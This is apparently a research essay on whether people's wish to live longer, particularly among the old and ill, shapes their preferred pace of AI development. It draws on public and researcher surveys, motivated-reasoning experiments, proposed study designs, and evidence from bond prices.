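Forecasters' lifespans are only weakly related to the dates they predict, but a wish to live longer could still affect how fast people want AI to develop. Bostrom argues that, other things being equal, the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch than the young and healthy. If people follow that interest, those with less time left to live should favor faster development more often than others who see the same danger in AI. This prediction should apply only to people who expect AI to extend life greatly and who want to live longer.

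Age is a rough guide to how much someone would gain from speed. A better one is how much faster development would raise their chance of living to see AI. On recent American death rates, a launch two years earlier than expected would raise that chance by roughly these numbers of percentage points:

| Age in 2026 | AI expected in 2028 | AI expected in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
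| 65 | 3 | 9 |
| 75 | 6 | 4 |

The gain from speed keeps rising with age among people who expect AI in 2028, but among those who expect it in 2050 it peaks in the mid-sixties, at ages that would be close to 90 by then. A 75-year-old who expects AI in 2050 gains less because she would probably miss it even if development sped up. Testing the prediction would therefore require asking people when they expect AI as well as how old they are.

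### What American polls find

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults whether AI was advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 per cent said too quickly, 19 per cent said the right pace, 16 per cent weren't sure, and only 2 per cent said too slowly. That 2 per cent is about a hundred people, too few to tell us much about the ages of those who want more speed. In practice, national polls compare people who think AI is moving too fast with people who are content with its pace.

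Several other polls report answers by age. YouGov (2026) asked Americans on 9–11 May about the pace of AI development. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reports that the Axios Harris survey of May 2025 asked 2,123 adults whether companies should "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". The table gives the share in each poll who thought AI was moving too fast or wanted companies to go slowly. The Pew age figures are from a companion article, *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026), which gives only the range across all groups.

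| Poll | All adults | Youngest group | Oldest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 63% | 61–65% | 61–65% |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 71% | 64% (under 30) | 79% (65 and over) |
| Axios Harris, May 2025 | 77% | 74% (Generation Z) | 91% (baby boomers) |

Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that, in a Fox News poll of registered voters, those aged 65 and over were also more likely than those under 30 to say AI was moving too fast. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) dates the poll to January and reports that 59 per cent of all respondents said "too quickly". In a second YouGov (2026) poll, which ended on 1 June, 28 per cent of adults under 45 thought the pace was about right, compared with 18 per cent of older adults.

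So older Americans don't favor speed more than younger ones, and in most of these polls they favor it less. If age affected people's views only through the wish to be saved from death, older people should favor speed more.

The questions are poor tests of whether people want speed, though. Axios Harris's wording ties going slowly to getting it right, which few people would oppose. Fox News asked about the use of AI, so an older voter may have thought of her bank's chatbot. None of the questions mentioned medicine or a longer life.

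The size of the age gap may also depend on whether people could say they weren't sure. The three answers in YouGov's early May poll add up to 100 per cent, so it apparently didn't offer that option. Pew did, and found almost no gap. On a different Pew question, about AI's effect on society, 8 per cent of under-30s and 21 per cent of over-65s were unsure. If the same shares were unsure about the pace, and 62 per cent of each group said "too quickly", leaving out the unsure would raise those figures to 67 and 78 per cent and produce most of YouGov's gap. Some of older people's apparent caution may therefore be uncertainty they couldn't express in the poll.

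Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also asked whether AI was developing faster than people had expected. In March 2026, 54 per cent of Generation Z and 54 per cent of baby boomers said it was. These answers don't show whether people wanted faster development, since someone surprised by the pace may welcome it or fear it.

### How many people have the incentive

An old person who doesn't expect AI to help her has no selfish reason to want it soon. In Pew's survey, only 17 per cent of people aged 65 and over expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, while 28 per cent expected a negative effect and 29 per cent weren't sure. In YouGov's June results, 45 per cent of adults under 45 expected AI to have a good effect on their own lives and 32 per cent expected a bad one. Among older adults, 31 per cent expected a good effect and 38 per cent a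 bad one. Americans are also split on AI in health care, where Quinnipiac University found 43 per cent expecting more good than harm and 45 per cent expecting more harm.

Many people also don't want a much longer life. The Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) asked 2,012 American adults whether they would have treatments that slowed ageing and let them live to at least 120. Fifty-six per cent said no and 38 per cent said yes, but 68 per cent thought most other people would want the treatments. Either they misjudged other people or some of them were reluctant to admit that they wanted the treatments themselves. *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* (Donner and colleagues, 2016) found that many more people wanted very long lives when the question guaranteed good health. Successful AI is supposed to bring good health as well as longer life,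 so the 38 per cent may understate how many people would want what it offers.

If 38 per cent of people want to live much longer, and a quarter of those expect AI to make it possible, then about one person in ten has this incentive to want faster AI development. The next table uses invented figures for the share of people who don't think AI is moving too fast.

| Age | The nine in ten without the incentive | The one in ten with it | Everyone |
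|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 34% | 50% | 36% |
| 70 | 17% | 57% | 21% |

The last column matches what YouGov found in early May for adults under 30 and those 65 and over. The old are 17 points less content with the pace than the young among people without the incentive, but 7 points more content among people with it. The interest in a longer life therefore shifts the gap between old and young by 24 points, yet the poll would still show old people asking for caution. The poll totals would be the same if nobody cared about living longer and each 30-year-old had a 36 per cent chance of being content and each 70-year-old a 21 per cent chance.

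The polls rule out a strong effect of self-interest among most old people, unless something else hides it. They can't rule out such an effect in a minority who follow AI closely and hope it will save them, the group usually suspected of letting self-interest shape their views.

### What AI researchers want

AI researchers have thought about the subject more than most people, and a far larger share of them want speed. AI Impacts has run its large survey of researchers four times, most recently in 2024, according to its *FAQ*. Respondents choose which speed of worldwide AI progress over the next five years would leave them most hopeful about humanity's future, assuming that any change in speed affects all projects equally. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the answers of 675 researchers. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian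 news site Portfolio, reports the answers from December 2024, which AI Impacts published in September 2026.

| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% | 25% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38% | 34% |

The researchers were almost evenly divided in 2024 (the figures add up to only 97 per cent), while only 2 per cent of Pew's sample thought AI was moving too slowly. On average, the same researchers put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at about 18 per cent. Many of them must have been willing to accept some danger, or thought that going slower wouldn't reduce it.

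Researchers differ from the public in almost every way that could affect this answer, including their salaries, their knowledge and the interest in AI that drew them to the field. We can therefore learn little about the effect of wanting to live longer by comparing the two groups. We could learn more by comparing older researchers with younger ones. The 2023 results break down views on danger by seniority, but not views on pace. Of all participants, 57.8 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome from human-level AI, such as extinction, compared with 48 per cent of those with 20 or more years in their field. If senior researchers do want more speed, their lower estimate of the danger might explain it.

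AI Impacts has published the anonymous answers from 2023, so anyone can look for a link between seniority and preferred pace. The sample would be modest, because each participant received only some of the questions. The question about when machines would outperform people at every task was answered by 62 per cent, and if AI Impacts assigned it independently of the question about pace, about 400 people answered both. The pace question also asks what would be best for humanity, so a researcher who wanted speed for his own sake but knew it was bad for everyone else could honestly answer "slower". His self-interest would affect his answer only if it had changed his view of what is good for humanity, or if he presented what he wanted for himself as what was best for humanity.

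AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers for the 2024 survey and analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio reports the survey team's warning that the sample probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who are some of the people who matter most here, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where the team found names. Senior people were also harder to reach in 2023, when authors with over 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to take part as the average person contacted. But Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates.

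In a newer and much smaller survey, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that almost 40 per cent wanted the most advanced systems developed more slowly, though with so few people, chance alone could move that figure by nine or ten points. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey, possibly the same one, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development.

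### An anonymous vote

In a 2023 forum post, one writer said he wanted AGI to arrive at the last moment when he and those close to him would still be alive. He included an anonymous poll so that readers who might otherwise hide this view could agree without giving their names. One commenter strongly agreed but had discussed the view with only one person, and planned to support it quietly rather than argue for it in public. Another expected the average person to find it revolting.

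But only people who opened a post on that subject could vote, and those with strong feelings were probably more likely to vote. A large vote in favour would show that some people on the forum hold the view, which the comments already show, but not how common it is, even among regular readers. Agreeing with the statement also doesn't mean wanting speed, since one young reader who agreed with every word of it wanted a pause. To test the prediction, the poll would also have needed to collect voters' ages, their estimates of the danger and the speed they wanted.

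### Self-interest in other political opinions

Research on politics gives some idea of how much self-interest might affect views on the speed of AI development. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed decades of mostly American survey research in *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991) and concluded that self-interest usually has little effect on what ordinary people think about policy. Party loyalty, ideology and racial attitudes predicted opinions much better than whether a policy would help or hurt the person answering. Self-interest had more effect when the personal stakes were large and clear. Homeowners, for example, were more likely to back the campaign that cut California's property taxes in 1978.

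The stakes in AI are very large but unclear. A homeowner could work out her saving from a tax bill, but a 70-year-old has to accept several contested claims about technology before she can tell whether faster AI development would help her. YouGov found, for example, that only 22 per cent of Americans agreed that if anyone builds a superintelligence, everyone will die. On Sears and Funk's account, most people's views on the pace of AI should therefore depend little on how long they expect to live.

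Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban disagree with that account in *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* (2014). They define interests to include a person's family, social group and way of life, as well as money in the near future. They find such interests reflected in opinions about government help for the poor, discrimination, and rules about sex and abortion. They also object to how researchers have tested for self-interest. In a typical study, researchers test whether income predicts a view on taxes after adjusting for ideology. If people with high incomes tend to become conservative partly because it suits them, adjusting for conservatism removes some of the effect the researchers are looking for.

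Suppose that 60 per cent of rich people and 40 per cent of poor people oppose a tax, and that the whole difference arises because more of the rich are conservative. Rich and poor conservatives oppose it equally, as do rich and poor liberals, so a study that adjusts for ideology will find that income has no effect. That conclusion is correct if people were conservative for reasons unrelated to their income, but not if their income made them conservative.

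Keeping a job is a more immediate interest than the hope of living for centuries, and people who worry about AI taking jobs tend to be more pessimistic about AI in general. YouGov found that 74 per cent of Americans who were very worried about AI replacing jobs their families depended on were pessimistic about its long-term effects, compared with 35 per cent of those who weren't worried at all. The survey doesn't show which opinion came first, so self-interest could explain the gap, or gloomy people may expect AI to be bad for both society and their own jobs.

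### What else changes with age

Any link between age and preferred speed could come from other differences between old and young people. Some of these differences would hide the effect of older people's self-interest in speed, and others would produce the same pattern without it.

Older people's unfamiliarity with AI probably hides the effect of self-interest. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 64 per cent of Generation Z said they knew a good amount or a great deal about AI. Among the Silent Generation, born between 1928 and 1945, 11 per cent did, and half said they knew hardly anything. People who barely know a technology have little reason to expect it to cure ageing. But half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned about AI, compared with 31 per cent of those who knew hardly anything, so the link between knowledge and alarm isn't simple.

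A retired person may be more relaxed about rapid AI progress than a 25-year-old because she has no job to lose, even if neither has thought about living much longer. Eighty-one per cent of Generation Z thought AI would reduce the number of jobs, against 57 per cent of the Silent Generation. A study that found that old people want faster progress would have to show that retirement didn't explain it.

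Trust in companies can change quickly. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults aged 18 to 29 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent in a year, while the share with none at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. Their remaining years of life hardly changed in that time, so if their views on the pace of AI shifted with their trust, the gap in views between old and young would have changed for reasons other than how long people had left to live.

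### A survey that could test it

The clearest evidence would come from comparing two age gaps, as in the invented table. The age gap among people without the incentive shows what age does for other reasons. If the gap among people with the incentive is different, the hope of a longer life may account for the difference. As an equation for each person, this is

speed = a + b·G + c·H + d·(G × H) + e·p + other factors,

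where "speed" is the pace the person wants, on a scale from much slower to much faster. G is how much an earlier launch would raise their chance of living to see life-extending AI. H is 1 if they expect such AI and want a longer life, and 0 otherwise. Their estimate of the danger is p, and the other factors include knowledge, trust, work, education and party. The number a is a starting level and has no special meaning here.

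The prediction is that d is above zero, where d measures how much more G affects people who hope for a longer life than it affects everyone else. The number b covers everything else associated with being old, so it could be negative, as the American polls suggest, without counting against the prediction.

Calculating G requires a date for when medicine will be able to stop ageing. It would be safer to use the same date for everyone, along with each person's age, sex and health, than to use the date each person expects. A person who wants speed might also have talked himself into an early date, and his G would then be partly a result of the bias under study. The analysis should be repeated with people's own dates as a check. The question about dates should ask when medicine will be able to stop ageing, not when AGI will arrive. In the October 2026 survey that Playtech reports, 22 per cent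 of researchers thought AGI already existed, even though medicine could not yet stop ageing.

A survey of 5,000 people, about the size of Pew's, could detect a difference as large as the example's 24 points. If a fifth of the sample were old, a fifth were young and a tenth of each group hoped for radical life extension, the comparison would rest on only about 100 hopeful people in each age group. Its standard error, the typical error due to chance, would be about seven points. To have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference, the survey would need about 20,000 people. Seeking out people who hope for radical life extension, especially old ones, would be cheaper.

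Old people with that hope may be unusual in other ways. A 75-year-old who expects AI to cure ageing is perhaps a retired engineer who has loved technology all his life, while a 25-year-old with the same hope may just have picked it up online. That difference in enthusiasm could make d positive even without self-interest. The survey could check by asking how fast people want a technology that won't affect how long they live, such as robots that mine asteroids. If hopeful old people want that sooner too, enthusiasm is the better explanation. The survey could also compare people of the same age who differ in health, since a serious illness shortens a person's remaining life without making them retired or unfamiliar with chatbots.

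The hardest decision is whether to control for p. Without this control, the analysis can't rule out that old people want more speed because they have honest reasons to think AI is safer. But controlling for p is open to Weeden and Kurzban's objection, because self-interest may have lowered old people's estimate of the danger. Suppose hopeful 70-year-olds put p ten points lower than hopeful 30-year-olds, with no such difference among other people, and that each ten points of p makes people nine points less likely to accept the current pace. Controlling for p would then cut the 24-point difference to 15. The other nine points could come from motivated reasoning about danger or from a sincere difference of opinion, and no regression on these answers can separate the two. An analyst should report the result both ways and treat the 15 points as the part of the effect that doesn't pass through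 beliefs about danger.

A value of d clearly above zero would support the prediction, especially if it were larger among the seriously ill and zero for the asteroid robots. It wouldn't show that old people were biased, because someone can want speed for her own sake, say so, and still have a sound view of the risk. It also wouldn't show that only old people were self-interested, because d would be just as large if hopeful young people were holding out for a safer launch they expected to live to see.

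A value close to zero would be evidence against the prediction if the survey included enough people with the relevant hopes and its margin of error were small enough to rule out an effect large enough to matter. It would be weaker evidence if people were hiding what they wanted, as the forum author suspected.

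## Experiments and choices made at personal cost

Old people who hope AI will cure ageing also differ from other old people in other ways, so a survey can't fully isolate how that hope affects their views. An experimenter can get closer by randomly choosing who receives a reason to want a conclusion. If one randomly chosen group reads something that gives them a stake in AI and the other doesn't, the two groups will still be about the same in age, politics, prior knowledge and enthusiasm for technology. A large difference in their later answers then comes from what they read. But a text can change what people know as well as what they want, so an experimenter studying motive has to separate the two effects.

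### Trusting a source that has told you nothing

The economist Michael Thaler separated them by giving people messages with no information in them. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler 2020) describes an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans answered factual questions on subjects such as crime, climate change and gun laws. They answered each question with a number they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. A message then told them whether the true answer was higher or lower than their number. It came either from "True News", which was always right, or from "Fake News", which was always wrong. Participants didn't know which, and had to estimate the chance that it was True News.

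Suppose a participant's number is 40, meaning she has said the truth is as likely to be above 40 as below it. By her own estimate, each source is then equally likely to send her the message "higher", so the message gives her no reason to trust the source more or less. If she trusts the source more when the message suits her party, her prior belief can't explain why.

On the nine political topics, participants thought that messages favouring their own party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages favouring the other side (standard error 0.6 points). The gap was statistically clear for eight of the nine topics and larger among strong partisans. On three neutral topics, participants' trust in the messages was between these two levels. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and got the same main results.

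He models the bias as an imaginary extra piece of evidence:

log-odds after the message = log-odds before + φ·Δm,

where Δm is how much more the person would like the message to be true than false, and φ is how far their wishes affect their judgement. An unbiased person has a φ of zero. If someone starts at 50 per cent and φ·Δm is 0.18, their trust rises to 54.5 per cent. A message they dislike as much lowers it to 45.5, which gives a gap of nine points.

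Nine points is a moderate bias, but it could add up if it recurred with every article a person read about AI. Thaler cites three earlier experiments that found people responded more to good news about themselves than to bad news, and five that didn't. He thinks these experiments had trouble detecting the bias because people respond too weakly to almost any news.

### When prior belief looks like motive

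Many other experiments on political reasoning used informative material. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue that this often undermines the experiments' conclusions. In one common design, everyone reads about a study with the same methods, but half the participants are told that its results support their side and half that they support the other. In another, everyone reads the same information, and only the party endorsing it differs. Participants usually think better of whatever favours their own side. Tappin and his co-authors object that the random assignment changed not only how welcome the material was, but also how well it fitted what participants already believed or how far they trusted its source.

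An unbiased reader can show the same pattern. In an example with invented numbers, a reader is 90 per cent sure that a certain kind of safety training works. She thinks a new study of it is equally likely to be good or worthless. A good study gets the right result 80 per cent of the time, and a worthless one 50 per cent of the time. If the study finds that the training works, she should be about 60 per cent confident that the study is good. If it finds that the training fails, she should be only 34 per cent confident, although the methods are the same. Her confidence is lower because a surprising result is more likely to come from a bad study, not because she wants the training to work.

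This objection concerns how researchers interpret their results and doesn't show that motivated reasoning is rare. It also applies to campaigners and developers who find fault with unwelcome studies of AI, since either group may have strong evidence from elsewhere.

### Meikle's studies of opinions about AI

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a University of Utah doctoral dissertation, Meikle (2018) looked for motivated reasoning about AI itself. In three of the six studies, he asked people to rate from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with claims about technological progress, some more welcome than others. He recruited the participants online and paid them 10 to 30 cents each.

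| Participants | Welcome version | Agreement | Unwelcome version | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 802 | Computers far surpass chimpanzees | 4.54 | Computers far surpass humans | 4.29 |
| 639 | Progress brings a benefit | 4.15 | The same progress brings a harm | 3.66 |
| 909 | Computers help with nearly all jobs and bring prosperity | 4.09 | Computers replace people in nearly all jobs and bring poverty | 3.48 |

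All three differences are statistically significant, and Meikle takes them as evidence that people reject conclusions they dislike. Each also has a duller explanation.

In the chimpanzee study, participants first chose how many times more or less intelligent humans (or chimpanzees) were than computers, and how fast computers were improving. Meikle then worked out what their choices implied fifty years later. Someone who said that humans were a thousand times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50 per cent a year learned that computers would end up about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. The gap in agreement was wider among people who had chosen growth of 50 per cent or more, at 4.89 for chimpanzees and 4.31 for humans. This is consistent with wounded pride, but people may also find it more plausible that a machine will outclass a chimpanzee, and the options (a hundred,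 a thousand or a million times) were too coarse to record how intelligent they thought either species was.

In the study of benefits and harms, one statement was that computers would be far more capable than humans in every way by 2080. The welcome version added that they could solve problems such as world hunger, and the unwelcome version that they could govern humans. Because these are different predictions, a reader could think the second less likely without disliking it more. A third group saw the statements with nothing added and agreed with them as much as the benefits group did, at 4.16. Adding a claim to a prediction can't make it more probable, so wishful thinking may have offset a small drop in the benefits group's agreement. Alternatively, participants may have paid little attention to the added words.

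The study of jobs also varied the date. Some people read that computers would take over by 2055, others by 2101 and others by 4516. Average agreement was 3.63 for the earliest date and 3.99 for the latest. Adding almost 2,500 years raised agreement by 0.36 points, less than the 0.61 points gained by changing the description from grim to cheerful. The ratings seem to reflect how people felt about a description more than when they expected it to come true, so they are weak evidence about timelines.

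Meikle's other studies tested whether people expect too little from AI because they underestimate exponential growth. When 455 people guessed what a dollar would be worth after 20 years, 61 per cent guessed too low at 10 per cent annual growth, and nearly 98 per cent did at 50 per cent. In September 2017, half or more of another 213 people dated each of four achievements to 2020 or later, although by Meikle's account computers had already managed all four. Such errors could make timelines too long without any wish being involved. Yet a further 388 people, who each forecast one of two milestones, did not give later dates than experts. For machines that could do most human jobs, the median date for an even chance was 2040, slightly earlier than the 2045 he reports for experts. For a machine that passes an hour-long Turing test, it was 2030, against the experts' 2040. (The experts had answered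 four to eight years before.)

None of the six studies changed what participants themselves stood to gain from AI arriving soon.

### Giving people a stake

An experimenter can change how long people think they have left to live by choosing which true figure to show them. A 75-year-old American can expect to live to about 87, but has only about a 4 per cent chance of being alive in 2050. The experimenter could take a group in their mid-seventies who hope AI will extend life, show each figure to a random half, and then ask everyone to judge the same study of a safety technique. Neither figure has any bearing on whether the technique works. If people who saw the discouraging figure rated a reassuring study higher and an alarming one lower than the others did, their stake in life-extending AI would be a plausible cause. Thinking about death might also make people judge everything differently,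 so the experimenter should include an unrelated study, such as one of a flood barrier.

Changing what people believe about AI's medical promise is harder. If half the participants read that AI will cure ageing, they also learn that the AI is very capable. A very capable AI might well be more dangerous, so any change in how they judge the risk could be a sensible response to that information. One solution is to describe the same AI and the same discovery to everyone, and vary only who can benefit. Half would read that the treatment works at any age, and half that it works only if begun in childhood. Adults would benefit only from the first treatment, but both groups would learn the same thing about the AI's capability.

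Here are invented results from such an experiment, in which adults rated a safety study out of ten. The study's methods were the same for everyone, and only its finding differed.

| Who the treatment helps | Study finds that a safety technique works | Study finds that it fails | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| People of any age | 6.6 | 5.2 | 1.4 |
| Only those who begin as children | 6.1 | 5.7 | 0.4 |

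The gap of 0.4 could come from prior beliefs, as Tappin and his co-authors warn. But participants were randomly assigned a treatment to read about, so prior beliefs should be about the same in both rows and can't explain why the gap is a full point wider in the top row. Parents might weaken the contrast, since a treatment for children is valuable to them too, so the experimenter could look separately at people without children.

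Thaler's method could serve as a further check, provided the questions have known answers. The date of transformative AI is unsuitable because it isn't yet known, but participants could be asked what share of AI researchers gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. A 2023 survey put that share at 57.8 per cent. Each participant would guess the share, receive the message "lower" or "higher", and say how far she trusts it. The message would contain no information about whether its source is reliable, so if people offered the treatment that works at any age put more trust in "lower", their stake would have affected their judgement.

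A clear result in any of these experiments would show that a personal stake can bias people's judgement of AI safety, but not how much it biases someone who has studied the subject for ten years. A null result would be weaker evidence, because reading a paragraph about an imaginary treatment motivates people much less than a real fear of dying does.

### Paying for accurate forecasts

Money can help to show whether people believe the forecasts they give. Take Victor, the invented executive who might tell a newspaper that the danger from AI is 2 per cent while believing it is 20, and suppose someone asks him about an event that will be settled within a year, such as a particular kind of AI accident. A researcher offers him

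$10 × (1 − (x − y)²),

where x is the probability he states, and y is 1 if the accident happens and 0 if it doesn't. If he really believes 20 per cent and says so, he can expect $8.40. If he says 2 per cent, he can expect about $8.08. Honesty always pays best under this rule, but here it pays only 32 cents better, which is nothing to a man with $30 million in shares. With a top payment of $1,000, he would lose about $32 by understating the danger.

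The researcher would offer a random half of the forecasters payment for accuracy, including some with a stake in the answer and some without. Suppose people with shares in AI companies gave a lower chance of an accident than other people when unpaid, but about the same chance when paid. Their unpaid answers would then have been partly for show, or careless. If payment left the gap unchanged, they would probably believe what they said. They could still be biased, because someone who has talked himself into a belief will bet on it. The sports fans in Massey's experiment also had a reward for accuracy, and after four months they were still too hopeful about their own teams.

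Paying people for accuracy doesn't work for the forecasts that matter most. Nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, and a prize paid in 2050 gives a 70-year-old little incentive. Researchers could instead pay forecasters immediately for matching the average answer of other forecasters, but this rewards them for repeating the common view and any bias in it.

### Counting people who hide a view

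The forum author who wanted AGI to arrive just in time to save him suspected that others felt the same but kept quiet. A list experiment can estimate how many people hold such a view without requiring anyone to admit it.

A researcher randomly divides 2,000 people into two groups of 1,000. People in the first group see four harmless statements, for example about travel, pets, cooking and phones, and say only how many they agree with. The second group does the same with those four statements and a fifth: "I want advanced AI in time to save my own life, even if waiting would be safer for everyone else." A person who answers "three" doesn't reveal which three. The two groups should agree with the harmless statements equally often, so any difference between their averages should come from the fifth. If the first group averages 2.10 statements and the second 2.28, the researcher estimates that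 18 per cent of people hold the view.

This privacy makes the estimate less precise. If the answers in each group have a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000), or 0.045, and the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. The true share could plausibly be from 9 to 27 per cent. Asking about 74 people directly would give an equally precise estimate if they answered honestly.

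Asking another 1,000 people directly would show how many people hide the view. If 6 per cent admitted to it, about 12 per cent of people would seem to be hiding it, again give or take 9 points. To find out whether older people hold the view more often than younger people, the researcher would need to split each age group between the two lists. With 1,000 people in each of the four resulting groups, the margin of error on the difference between old and young would be more than 12 points.

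The method fails if the fifth statement changes how people respond to the others, or if some people are so uneasy about it that they lower their count. It also reveals the views of anyone who agrees with all five, so the harmless statements should be chosen so that few people would agree with all of them. The method can estimate how many people have a wish, but it doesn't measure whether the wish has affected their forecasts.

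### A preference for the present pace

In the surveys of AI researchers described earlier, nearly three in ten thought that the current speed of AI progress was best. Some may have worked out that it suits them or humanity, while others may like it because they are used to it. In 2006, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to check for this kind of bias, called the reversal test, in their writing on human enhancement. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase something and also bad to decrease it, they owe an explanation of why the present level is best. If they can't give one, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

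The calculations of optimal delay show that the best pace can lie between the extremes. But today's pace came from competition, chip supplies and investors' moods. Nobody chose it to maximise anyone's chance of survival, so it would be a coincidence if it were the best pace for a person's own life.

Bostrom and Ord added a double reversal test for people who answer that change itself has drawbacks. In a version about AI, a chip shortage is about to slow AI down, and a government could keep up the present pace by paying for new factories. A defender of the present pace approves. Some years later the shortage ends, and with the new factories running, AI will go faster than before. If the defender doesn't want the government to close the factories, he seems to accept a faster pace after all, and it is unclear why he opposed one before the shortage. The test also works in the other direction,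 with a windfall of chips and a tax that offsets it.

Bostrom and Ord discuss several ways to pass the test. One applies to traits such as body temperature, which evolution may have tuned so that any change does harm, but nothing comparable has tuned the pace of AI. Another is that changing course can itself do harm, though this happens once while the benefits may last. A third is that a change may carry unknown risks. People would most naturally give this reply about AI, but it is weaker than it looks because continuing at today's speed will alter the world more than slowing down would. Someone wary of the unknown therefore has more reason to slow down than to keep the current pace.

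Other philosophers deny that a preference for the status quo is always a mistake. Jacob Nebel has argued that it can be rational to favour valuable things because they already exist, even over slightly better replacements. This may justify reluctance to let AI remake human life, but it does not seem to justify attachment to a particular rate of progress.

The test identifies people whose views on speed are mostly habit, so that nobody mistakes the habit for a calculated wish to survive. Whether someone passes or fails is not direct evidence about self-interest.

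### Saving, health and cryonics

People can also reveal what they believe through choices that require them to give something up. A forecaster who says AI will transform the world by 2030 but pays as much into her pension as her colleagues do may be hedging or may not fully believe her forecast. Before using such choices as a test, we have to work out what each belief would lead a self-interested person to do.

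| What the person expects | Retirement saving | Care over health | Cryonics |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI soon, and it cures ageing | Less | Much more | Useful mainly to the old and ill |
| AI soon, and it kills everyone | Less | Less | Pointless |
| AI after their own death, and it cures ageing | As usual | More | Useful |
| No transformative AI | As usual | As usual | Unlikely to work |

Someone who expects to be either dead or very rich in ten years has little use for a pension. Low saving is therefore a sign of short timelines among both the hopeful and the fearful, while care over health distinguishes the two groups. In the worked case, a launch today gives a person 1,120 expected years of life, so an activity with a 1 per cent chance of killing them beforehand shortens their expected life by about 11 years. The same activity shortens it by about five months for someone who expects 40 more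 years and no AI. A person who says AI will soon cure ageing but rides a motorcycle without a helmet isn't acting on that belief, while a person who expects to die by 2030 has less to lose by taking the same risk.

Signing up for cryonics is good evidence that someone wants a much longer life, since it takes money and paperwork and attracts some ridicule. It is poor evidence that they want AI sooner, because a person who expects preservation to work loses less by waiting for AI.

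Even saving is harder to interpret than the table suggests. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over people's work and each household controls a share of the AI labour that depends on its wealth when the AI arrives. Households that expect this have an extra reason to save beforehand. A researcher who sincerely holds short timelines might therefore save half her salary or none of it.

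These choices also have ordinary explanations. A 28-year-old may have no pension because of their age rather than their views on AI. The most informative comparison would be between the same people's saving and health habits before and after their timelines changed.

### What bond prices suggest

Investors put money behind their expectations, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that their expectations about AI should appear in long-term real interest rates, meaning interest after inflation. People who expect to be far richer later have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Lenders then become scarce, and borrowers have to offer more. In the standard model,

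real interest rate = ρ + δ + θ·g,

where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption, and θ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1, growth is 2 per cent and extinction is out of the question, the rate is 3 per cent. A 5 per cent yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8. Growth of 30 per cent a year, which Chow and his co-authors use as their threshold for transformative AI that goes well, would raise it to 31. If investors were certain that such growth would begin in twenty years, a thirty-year bond bought today would have to pay an average of about 12 per cent a year.

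Long-term real rates were far below that. In the forum post that became the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were badly underestimating it. They support the general link between growth and interest rates with prices of inflation-linked bonds in four countries and surveys of inflation forecasts from 89.

The argument is useful here because traders lose money if they base prices on what they hope will happen. If a group of AI researchers expects AI much sooner than bond traders do, one side has to be wrong, and the researchers can't dismiss the traders as people with nothing at stake. But the argument can't show why the two groups disagree. The researchers may know more about AI, and a trader who agreed with them might have to wait years for the price to move.

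The link between AI and interest rates is also disputed. A reply in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) was that economic growth can take different forms. An extra dollar will matter less in a rich future if growth means more of the goods people already have, but it may matter more if growth brings goods that don't exist today. Someone who thinks that in 2045 money will buy another century of life has a strong reason to save for it. The usual prediction about saving is thus least reliable for the people whose self-interest is most in question.

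A forum reader similarly argued that a person who fears extinction might plan for the case in which it doesn't happen, since plans matter only in that case. The reader compared this to a card player in a losing position, who does best by assuming that the cards he needs will come up. The reader also doubted that people expecting catastrophe really go on spending sprees.

Market responses to AI news do not fit the theory well. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied American bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases that were good news about AI progress according to a crowdsourced forecast, when Chow and his co-authors would expect yields to rise. Andrews and Farboodi also found falling yields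 in an earlier version of the paper, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024.

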